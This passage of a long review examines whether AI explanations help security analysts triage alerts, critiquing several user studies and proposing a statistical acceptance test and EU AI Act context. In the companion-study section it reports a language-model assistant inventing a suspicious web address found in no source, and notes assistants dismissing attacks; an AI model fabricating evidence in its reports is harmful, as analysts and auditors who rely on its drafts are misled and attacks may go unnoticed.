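- **Counterfactual:** for example, that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a threat list, sometimes with sliders for trying other values.
- **Hybrid:** the confidence bar, with a rationale that the user could open.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
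|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust questionnaire, 0 to 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Every condition included some kind of explanation, so the nearest thing to a control is the confidence bar, which gives no reasons. Compared with the bar, the hybrid display raised the number of right decisions from about 62 to 79 out of 96. Counterfactuals also improved accuracy but required more effort, much as they did in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

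The accuracy result looks too strong for such a small experiment. With four alerts per display, a person who has a 74% chance of getting each one right will typically score about 22 percentage points above or below that average by chance. The paper's test of accuracy (F = 18.42, p < 0.001) implies a variation of only about 9 points. This could happen if nearly everyone got the same alerts right and wrong. With the 22-point variation expected from chance, F would be about 2.9 and the result would be of borderline statistical significance.

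The paper also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, so over-reliance can't be calculated. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire and goes up with trust, whether or not the AI deserves it. The paper calls participants' changes of mind with the hybrid display "justified", but its definition counts every change. Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, although the paper gives no separate accuracy figures for analysts and students. It describes its design advice as preliminary because of the sample size.

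The second experiment tested an assistant that shortens what people have to read by selecting the parts of an alert worth looking at. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built the assistant, called *ContextBuddy*. Because records of real investigations are scarce, they first trained software agents to classify network events by requesting groups of features, such as packet counts. They then trained ContextBuddy to imitate the agents' choices.

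ContextBuddy improved the agents' F1 score by 2.5% on one public data set and 9% on another. However, the agents accepted its suggestions whenever a classifier became more confident, so these results don't show how people would use it.

Thirteen people then tried ContextBuddy, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts with all the features visible and four with only those ContextBuddy selected, which also made the explanation shorter. Accuracy was 65.4% with all the features and 86.5% with the selected ones, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations help, because participants said they used the SHAP explanations about equally in both conditions.

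Even that result depends heavily on one kind of alert. Participants made 34 right decisions out of 52 without ContextBuddy and 45 with it. Seven of the 11 extra right decisions were on harmless events that the AI tended to label as attacks. Nobody got these events right without ContextBuddy, and ContextBuddy alone got only one of the three right. Since the researchers rotated the alerts between the two conditions, all seven decisions may have come from the people who saw that one event with ContextBuddy's help.

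In a third condition, participants could switch between the selected features and the full set, and accuracy fell back to 65.4%. This condition always came last, so participants may have been tired. They also described the two views as two versions of ContextBuddy, which sometimes gave conflicting evidence. An expert might resolve such a conflict more easily.

### Weak evidence from simulated triage

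An AI's tone and early accuracy may affect whether analysts accept its advice. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants, not all of them analysts, triage a stream of simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They report that some participants gradually came to accept nearly all of the AI's advice, while those who received misleading advice early stayed sceptical even after the AI improved. Participants also accepted assertively worded advice more often than hedged advice.

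These effects are plausible, but the paper gives no sample size or test statistics. According to the paper, every participant also saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour. If so, everyone met the early mistakes at the same point, and the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, by Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), includes no human decisions at all. The researchers compared three ways of showing a detector's confidence, and represented the analyst in each case by a fixed rule. For a random forest on a public intrusion data set, the results were:

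| Display | Escalate if the score is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.50 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | 0.70 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Corrected confidence, with advice based on costs | 0.091 | 77 | 18,007 |

The last threshold assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.091. Lowering the threshold this far will catch more attacks, so the table shows the benefit of changing the decision rule, not the screen. The researchers also added a safety rule to escalate any alert with a corrected score between 0.45 and 0.55, but it never changed a decision because every score in that range is already above the threshold. They plan an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners, since the current results can't show whether analysts would follow the advice.

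### What practitioners say about explanations

Practitioners usually tell researchers that they want context. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 248 SOC professionals and interviews with 24 analysts on four continents. Participants preferred detailed context and a clear rationale to a dashboard that only presented results. The paper also summarises an earlier study by Mink and colleagues (2023), which found that machine-learning tools often lacked explanations with enough context to act on.

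Explanations may leave out what an analyst needs, as an example from the survey paper shows. A log line records a failed password for an invalid user called "admin" from a particular address. The paper describes how eight explainers, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, would explain the alert. Nearly all of them point to the user name, the failed log-in or the address, which the analyst can already see in the log line. To decide what to do, the analyst needs to know which machine has that address and whether it has done this before.

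Most worryingly, the survey's participants were willing to accept less accurate output from an AI if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Rastogi and colleagues present this as a reason to improve explanations. The same willingness could also lead to over-reliance, because a wrong verdict can come with relevant evidence too. Roch and colleagues' participants lost trust after using explanations, so what people say in a survey may not predict how they will react to a real tool.

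Rastogi and colleagues propose adapting explanations to the reader's job, with a short summary for an analyst doing triage and more technical detail for a specialist who searches for hidden attackers. They suggest this would make triage more efficient. Their survey and interviews can support the claim that analysts want such a design, but measuring its effect would take a trial.

Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 analysts, engineers and security chiefs for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* ("infobesity" means information overload). They argue that AI tools reduce the work of reading raw events but add "explanation load", the work of reading and checking confidence scores, attributions and records of where the evidence came from. A later University at Buffalo article, *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*,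 gives the number of interviews as 32, so the sample had probably grown. The university states that AI wrote the article and a member of staff edited it.

The interviewees' trust in the AI rose after visible successes and fell after errors. When they disagreed with it, they also asked whether they could defend their decision to an auditor or regulator. According to the University at Buffalo article, some organisations require formal documentation when staff override an AI. This creates a useful record, but it could increase over-reliance by making it more work to reject a wrong verdict than to accept it.

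### Explanations in working SOCs

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, describes a pilot at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The researchers added unobtrusive logging to analysts' security operations tools and observed what happened when explanations became available. Analysts made little use of the explanation tools, and the tools did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers concluded that designers have to consider analysts' workflows and surroundings as well as how readily analysts trust explanations.

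A more recent deployment had a very different reception. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI companion in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during a 14-month study and built the companion around the routine they learned. A language model on the SOC's own hardware searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses in outside databases, and drafts the report that an analyst files to close a ticket. The draft contains a verdict, a recommendation and the evidence for them.

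From late April to the end of July 2026, six analysts used the companion on 108 real tickets. All had at least six months' experience in the SOC, which recruits mostly students. Three handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%).

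The paper's counts are detailed enough to work out how every verdict changed:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts often had information that the companion lacked. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as benign involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which is common at a university where students run their own devices. In another case, the companion reported that a machine had a specific piece of malware that the alert mentioned only in a reference link.

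Banstola and colleagues take such corrections as a sign that analysts did not trust the companion blindly. This is fair for alerts the companion called malicious or uncertain. But analysts accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts, and a wrong benign verdict can let an attacker through. The study did not independently check which verdicts were right. Even if a review of all 38 found no mistakes, the companion's error rate on similar tickets could still be as high as about 8%. Such a review is worth doing because SOC assistants dismissed many attacks in Tsegai and colleagues' test.

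Analysts began to use the companion regularly only after it could show where its evidence came from. The first version reported search results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. In the first four weeks, analysts used the companion on three tickets, or 1.4% of the total. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of the page behind each result, as analysts already did in their own reports. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of later tickets, and in the last four weeks they used the companion on 47.9% of all tickets. The researchers also improved the report layout during this period, and analysts had time to get used to the tool, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase.

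An analyst can use a screenshot to confirm a fact in seconds, because the language model writes only text and can't produce the image. An auditor can also inspect the screenshot, which fits the concern with defensibility in Singh and Mulgund's interviews. But it doesn't show that the fact led to the companion's verdict.

The companion could still make up details. In one draft, it named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst found the error by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent the companion follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, so they might have missed other cases.

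The three main users said that the companion saved them time, and the researchers estimate the saving at 30% to 50%. The evidence for this is mixed:

| Analyst | Median time with the companion | Own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

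The measured times include interruptions, so they may understate the saving. But the estimates came from memory, and analysts chose which tickets to give to the companion. If they chose the easy ones, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. A5's figures could indicate a saving or a loss, depending on how many of the 19 tickets were complex.

Banstola and colleagues cite two other studies of working analysts using language models. In one, 45 analysts made 3,090 queries over ten months, mostly for help interpreting data and wording reports, and made the decisions themselves. The other involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while writing them with the model's help could save analysts effort and made the summaries easier to read.

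### Why the results conflict

| Study | Participants | Alerts | Comparison without explanations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roch and colleagues | 139 people, security knowledge | Domain-blocking experiment | Yes | No gain in performance, lower trust |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Simulated | No, but one display gave only confidence | Accuracy from 65% to 82%, depending on the display |
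| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, mostly new to intrusion detection | Public data set | No | Accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% with fewer features |
| Malamas and Koutras | Number not given, some not analysts | Simulated | No | Wording and early errors seemed to affect reliance |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | Working analysts | Live operations | Pilot deployment | Little use, no gain in accuracy |
| Banstola and colleagues | 6 working analysts | 108 real tickets | No | Text reused on 91%, verdict kept on 67% |

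The sharpest conflict is between Roch and colleagues, who found no gain, and Rajhans, who found a gain of up to 17 points. Roch and colleagues' result deserves more weight on whether explanations help at all, because their experiment was designed to answer that question and had almost six times as many participants. Their result also agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations added nothing to an answer with a confidence score. Rajhans's experiment still gives a SOC some reason to try a hybrid display before a long written rationale.

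Singh and colleagues' participants may have benefited because they lacked expertise. People who have never used an intrusion detection system don't know which of several dozen features matter, so a shorter list saves them from guessing. Roch and colleagues' participants already had their own criteria and had to weigh the AI's reasons against them. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment covered here gave the same explanations to novices and experienced analysts and reported each group's accuracy separately.

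The content of the explanation probably matters too. Analysts at Sandia largely ignored explanation tools, while the university's analysts came to rely on a companion that did searches they would otherwise have done themselves. They may have valued the companion more for the work it saved than for the quality of its explanations. Its screenshots also gave them material they could check, like the highlighted passages that helped people match papers with reviewers.

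Workload results differ for a similar reason. Rajhans's counterfactual display, which had sliders for people to move, scored 21 points higher for workload than the confidence bar. Roch and colleagues found no increase in workload. An unchanged score may mean that people ignored the explanation, as Sandia's analysts mostly did.

The laboratory tasks were also much shorter than real triage. Participants took about 20 seconds per alert in Rajhans's study and two to three minutes in Singh and colleagues' study, while the university's three main users had medians of 8 to 21 minutes per ticket. In 20 seconds, a person can read an explanation but has little time to check it by searching a log, as an analyst with several minutes can. A display that improves quick judgements may therefore add little to a full investigation.

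Only the Sandia pilot and the university study in the table observed working analysts with live alerts. The Sandia pilot measured accuracy, but it predates today's language-model assistants. The university study is current, and it showed that analysts put an AI's evidence into their own reports while changing many of its verdicts. Nobody checked those verdicts independently, so the study can't show whether the companion led analysts to miss attacks.

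## An acceptance test for a security operations centre

Published trials can't settle whether an explainer will help a particular SOC, because the result depends on the detector, the alerts and the analysts. Each SOC has to run its own test. The procedure below combines control tests, fidelity tests and user trials into one sequence. It is not an established standard, and its pass marks are examples to adjust.

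### Writing down the claim

Nobody can test the claim that "the explanations are good". A testable claim names the model, the alerts, the decision and the error that matters most. For the worked alert's detector, it might be:

- **Model:** version 3 of the detector, with an alarm threshold of 0.50.
- **Alerts:** alarms from office workstations.
- **Decision:** whether the analyst closes the alert or escalates it.
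- **Error that matters most:** closing an alert that belongs to an attack.
- **What the explanation must do:** if removing one feature would have stopped the alarm, rank such a feature first. In the worked alert, that feature is S.

The claim also limits how many properties the SOC has to test. A speaker at a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. The seminar's organisers write in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) that optimising for every criterion at once is rarely feasible, and they recommend setting priorities according to how people will use the explanation.

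### The order of the tests

The SOC runs the quickest tests first, so that analysts don't spend hours on an explainer that a script could have rejected. It sets every pass mark before it sees any results.

| Test | Example of a pass condition | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Scrambling the detector changes the explanation far more than a repeat run does, and a planted tag misses the top five in at most 5% of alerts | The explainer or its settings are unsuitable |
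| Fidelity on valid data | The top feature is correct in all of 300 random alerts | The explainer misdescribes this detector, or the claim is too broad |
| Repeatability and coverage | In 99% of alerts, a usable explanation arrives within ten seconds and repeat runs give the same top feature | The explainer needs more copies of the input, or the screen must say that no explanation is available |
| Trial with analysts | Analysts accept fewer wrong "benign" verdicts, and the extra work stays below a set limit | The explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't help with triage |
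| Silent use | Fidelity and coverage on live alerts match the earlier results | The recorded alerts were not representative |
| Monitoring | Regular samples stay within the same limits | Something has changed, and the SOC should withdraw the explanations until it knows what |

Before the trial, experts review explanations from the explainers that passed the technical tests. If they find an artefact, fixing the detector means retraining it, so the tests start again with the new version.

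A good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another. An explainer that scored 1.00 for repeatability, 1.00 for coverage and 0.10 for fidelity would average 0.70, but it would reliably give wrong explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues keep six scores separate for this reason. They say their audit supports technical screening before investigators use an explainer.

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, also argue for combining numerical tests with expert review. They tested nine explainers on system logs, malware and manipulated images. They concluded that numerical scores alone can mislead, because explainers may give high importance to irrelevant features, and that expert opinion alone can't measure accuracy or stability. But an explainer can be correct to give an irrelevant feature high importance, as it is for sensor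 7.

### Running the fidelity test

The tester can find the right answer for the claim above by testing every feature. In each sampled alert, the tester changes one feature at a time to its value in a normal event, adjusts any features that depend on it, and records whether the alarm stops. The explainer fails on an alert if changing its top feature doesn't stop the alarm but changing another feature does. If no single feature change stops the alarm, the tester replaces the alert with another and reports how often this happened.

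With 135 features and 300 alerts, this takes 40,500 runs of the detector, which is little work for most detectors. If the 135 runs for one alert finish quickly enough, the SOC can show their results on screen instead of using an explainer for this question.

The altered inputs should at least obey the protocol rules. Checking that real packets could have produced them is harder, because the tester has to reconstruct the event.

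El-Mahmoud and colleagues define leakage as the probability that at least one input used for an explanation breaks a rule. Leakage can be high even when few inputs break a rule. If each of LIME's 500 altered copies has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, about 99% of explanations will involve at least one copy that does. A SOC should therefore log the explainer's queries and report both leakage and the share of inputs that break a rule.

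If a language model writes the explanations, the fidelity test also has to check the cited events against the logs and rerun the model on altered records.

### How many alerts to sample

If an explainer fails on a share $p$ of alerts, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random alerts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the SOC tests 300 alerts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence. One failure in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. To get it back below 1%, the SOC would need a total of 473 alerts with no more than one failure.

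A rule of no failures is strict. An explainer with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would still fail this test 78% of the time. If the SOC can tolerate a rate of 1%, it should consider a larger sample with a few permitted failures. But it has to set the sample size and the number of permitted failures in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding alerts until the explainer passed.

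The limit applies only to the kind of alerts in the sample. If 30 of the 300 alerts are about phishing and none fails, the failure rate for phishing could still be 9.5%. The tester should also cap the number of alerts from any one source, because 200 alerts from one misconfigured server may amount to little more than one alert repeated.

### How many analysts a trial needs

Suppose analysts accept 40% of the AI's wrong verdicts without explanations, and the SOC wants to detect a fall to 25%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real), the number of wrong-AI decisions in each group is

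$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.75]}{(0.40 - 0.25)^2} \approx 149$$

This assumes that every decision is independent. In practice, some analysts accept almost everything and others check almost everything, so ten decisions by one person contain less information than one decision each by ten people. If each analyst makes $m$ such decisions and any two by the same analyst have a correlation of $\rho$, the tester multiplies the number by

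$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 10 decisions per analyst and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 283 decisions, or 29 analysts. A trial with two groups, one with explanations and one without, would need 58 analysts, and adding a placebo group would bring the total to 87.

If every analyst works under both conditions, the test needs far fewer decisions, because each person's general tendency to accept verdicts cancels out. The factor becomes $1 - \rho$, or 0.9. About 134 decisions per condition are then enough, which 14 analysts can provide if each judges 10 wrong verdicts in each condition. The calculation assumes that explanations affect all analysts equally, so a few more analysts would be prudent. Each analyst also needs different alerts in each condition, and half of them should start with the explanations. Even then, someone who learns about sensor 7 from an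 explanation may remember it when working without explanations.

### Why the trial needs extra wrong verdicts

Suppose an AI judges 10,000 alerts a month, of which 100 belong to attacks, and wrongly calls 10 of those 100 benign. An analyst would have to review the whole month's alerts to see all 10 mistakes, and a random sample of 100 alerts would probably contain none. The trial therefore has to include a much higher proportion of wrong verdicts than the live queue does. These can come from past incidents and from exercises in which a friendly team imitates an attacker. Exercises matter because past incidents include only the attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

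The results then need re-weighting. The tester calculates the error rate separately for each kind of verdict and multiplies it by the number of such verdicts in the live queue. Here is an invented trial in which each of the 29 analysts in a group saw ten verdicts of each kind:

| AI's verdict | Live alerts a month | Analysts' errors without explanations | Analysts' errors with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
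| "Benign", right | 9,700 | 5% | 8% |
| "Benign", wrong | 10 | 40% | 25% |
| "Malicious", right | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 200 | 50% | 40% |

Explanations raise accuracy from 74% to 79% in the trial, but in the live queue they would lower it from 94.0% to 91.3%, because analysts would reject more of the 9,700 correct "benign" verdicts. The SOC cares more about missed attacks, which would fall from 13 to 11.5 a month, and needless investigations, which would rise from 585 to 856 a month. At ten minutes each, the extra investigations would take about 30 hours for every additional attack caught. Some SOCs would accept that and others wouldn't, so each needs to set its limit on extra work beforehand.

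The re-weighted figures are much less certain than they look. Allowing for correlation within analysts, the rise from 5% to 8% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Across 9,700 alerts, the change could be anywhere from 240 fewer needless investigations to 830 more. The trial was too small to estimate the extra work, although it was large enough to study wrong verdicts.

The number of wrong "benign" verdicts in the live queue is also hard to establish. If the SOC fully investigates 300 random "benign" verdicts and finds no attacks, there could still be about 97 wrong ones a month. If there were 97 rather than 10, explanations would prevent about 15 missed attacks a month rather than 1.5. The SOC should therefore calculate the result for a range of plausible rates.

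Over-sampling could also make the trial understate over-reliance, because analysts who notice that half the verdicts are wrong will probably be more suspicious than they are at work.

### Silent use and monitoring

In silent use, the explainer runs on live alerts, but analysts don't see the explanations. The SOC repeats the fidelity and coverage tests on these alerts and checks that the live detector and the explainer's copy of it give the same scores. This period should be long enough to include infrequent but routine events, such as monthly backups and software updates. Silent use also gives the SOC up-to-date counts of each verdict for the re-weighting.

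In the first month of showing explanations, the SOC can show them on a random half of the alerts. With 9,700 correct "benign" verdicts, that would cut the margin of error on analysts' rejection rate to about one percentage point, which is precise enough to estimate the extra work.

After that, small samples can detect large changes. If the explainer's failure rate rises to 5%, a weekly sample of 59 alerts has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Random sampling works badly for missed attacks. In the example, analysts would close about 9,000 alerts a month with explanations, and fewer than 12 would be attacks. A reviewer who checked 100 random closures a month would find a missed attack about once in eight months. Replaying recorded attacks in the live queue, with management's approval and a way to stop the response, would give the SOC more evidence about over-reliance.

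### What makes the result invalid

An acceptance result covers only the system that the SOC tested, and even a small change to that system can alter the correct explanation. For example, raising the worked detector's alarm threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 leaves the formula and the Shapley values unchanged, but it changes which removals stop the alarm. Under the old threshold, only removing sensor 7 did. Under the new one, removing either the script or the new domain does too, because the score falls to 0.65.

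| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone retrains the detector or moves its threshold | All technical tests, and the trial if the detector now makes different mistakes |
| The SOC adds a data source or changes how it records features | Validity rules, fidelity, coverage and silent use |
| A supplier updates the explainer or the language model | All technical tests, and the trial if the explanations look different |
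| The screen shows different wording, colours or numbers of features | Trial with analysts |
| Attackers change their methods | Fidelity and coverage on new attacks, and the trial with new wrong verdicts |

Changes in attackers' behaviour are the hardest to handle because attackers don't announce them. The SOC can set a trigger, such as a new type of attack in its incident reports or a sharp change in which features rank highest in explanations. It should also set an expiry date, so that the result lapses even if nobody notices a change.

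### What a small SOC can do

A SOC with four analysts can still run all the technical tests, which need recorded alerts and a script but hardly any analyst time. If a supplier runs the detector, the SOC needs permission to submit altered inputs and see their scores. Without that permission, it can test only on recorded events.

Four analysts are too few for a normal trial. Even if each judged 10 wrong verdicts in both conditions, the trial could reliably detect only a very large fall in over-reliance, from 40% to about 15%. Several SOCs with the same product could run the trial separately and combine their counts without sharing confidential logs. If that isn't possible, a short session with replayed attacks is still worthwhile. No statistical test is needed to recognise a serious problem if all four analysts close the same attack after reading a convincing explanation.

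A small SOC can also accept explanations for a narrower purpose. Analysts could use them to decide which log to open first, but not to justify closing an alert. A wrong explanation would then usually waste only a few minutes. This seems the most sensible choice for a SOC that can't measure over-reliance.

### What official texts require

The American standards agency NIST proposed four principles for systems meant to be explainable. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) say that such a system should provide reasons, make them understandable to the intended reader, and operate only under the conditions it was designed for. Its explanations should also correctly reflect how it produced its output. They call this fourth principle explanation accuracy, which is the same as fidelity, and distinguish it from whether the output is right.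 They set no pass mark, and noted in 2021 that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

The European Union's AI Act has binding requirements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

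The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that the people in charge of human oversight must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output too much. Neither article specifies a fidelity test or a maximum rate of over-reliance. An analyst can be aware of automation bias and still accept wrong verdicts, so a training certificate would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

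These duties do not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in critical infrastructure and employment. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III.

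Many SOC tools will probably fall outside these duties. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components, but under recital 55 of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to draft guidelines, gives an out-of-scope example close to a SOC's work. The system monitors an energy grid's network traffic, alerts security staff to possible intrusions and operates independently of the systems controlling the physical grid.

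The word "solely" leaves some doubt about tools with a second purpose. According to the Commission's page, camera and radar systems that protect a site's physical perimeter are high-risk. Under the amending law, whether a tool has a safety function depends on whether its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A SOC should therefore take legal advice if its detector can also shut down industrial equipment. It should also do so if the detector monitors employees, because employment is a separate area in Annex III.

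### Recording the attribution

A SOC can't repeat a test unless it knows exactly how the explainer was set up. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for attributions, which they describe as a proposal and not a standard ratified by the research community. Here it is with the worked alert's Shapley values filled in:

| Item | Entry for the worked alert |
|---|---|
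| 1. Model, training and explained output | Detector version 3, its training data, and the alarm score (not the verdict) |
| 2. Features and display | Four yes/no features, with signed values, highest first |
| 3. Baseline | All features at zero |
| 4. Meaning of an absent feature | Set to zero, with no repair needed |
| 5. Path or sampling design | All 24 orders of adding the features |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Values sum to 0.85, and a feature the detector ignores gets zero |
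| 7. Approximation and random seeds | Exact calculation, so none |
| 8. Control test | Rank correlation of −0.32 with the scrambled detector's values |
| 9. Fidelity and stability | Removing the top feature stops the alarm, and switching N off leaves the other values unchanged |
| 10. Known failure modes | Separate scores hide the interaction of M and D, and a baseline from sensor 7 would hide the artefact |

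The checklist records what a tester did, but an explainer with terrible scores can still have a complete checklist. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples, for a credit-risk model, gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no score for a random attribution, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. It also reports a comparison with "random weights", although the model is made of decision trees, which have no weights to randomise. A SOC should record exactly what it randomised and report a random attribution's score next to every explainer score.

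None of the ten items covers the people who read the explanation. The SOC has to add the written claim, the pass marks and the date it set them, the trial's results for each kind of verdict, and the changes that would require a new test.
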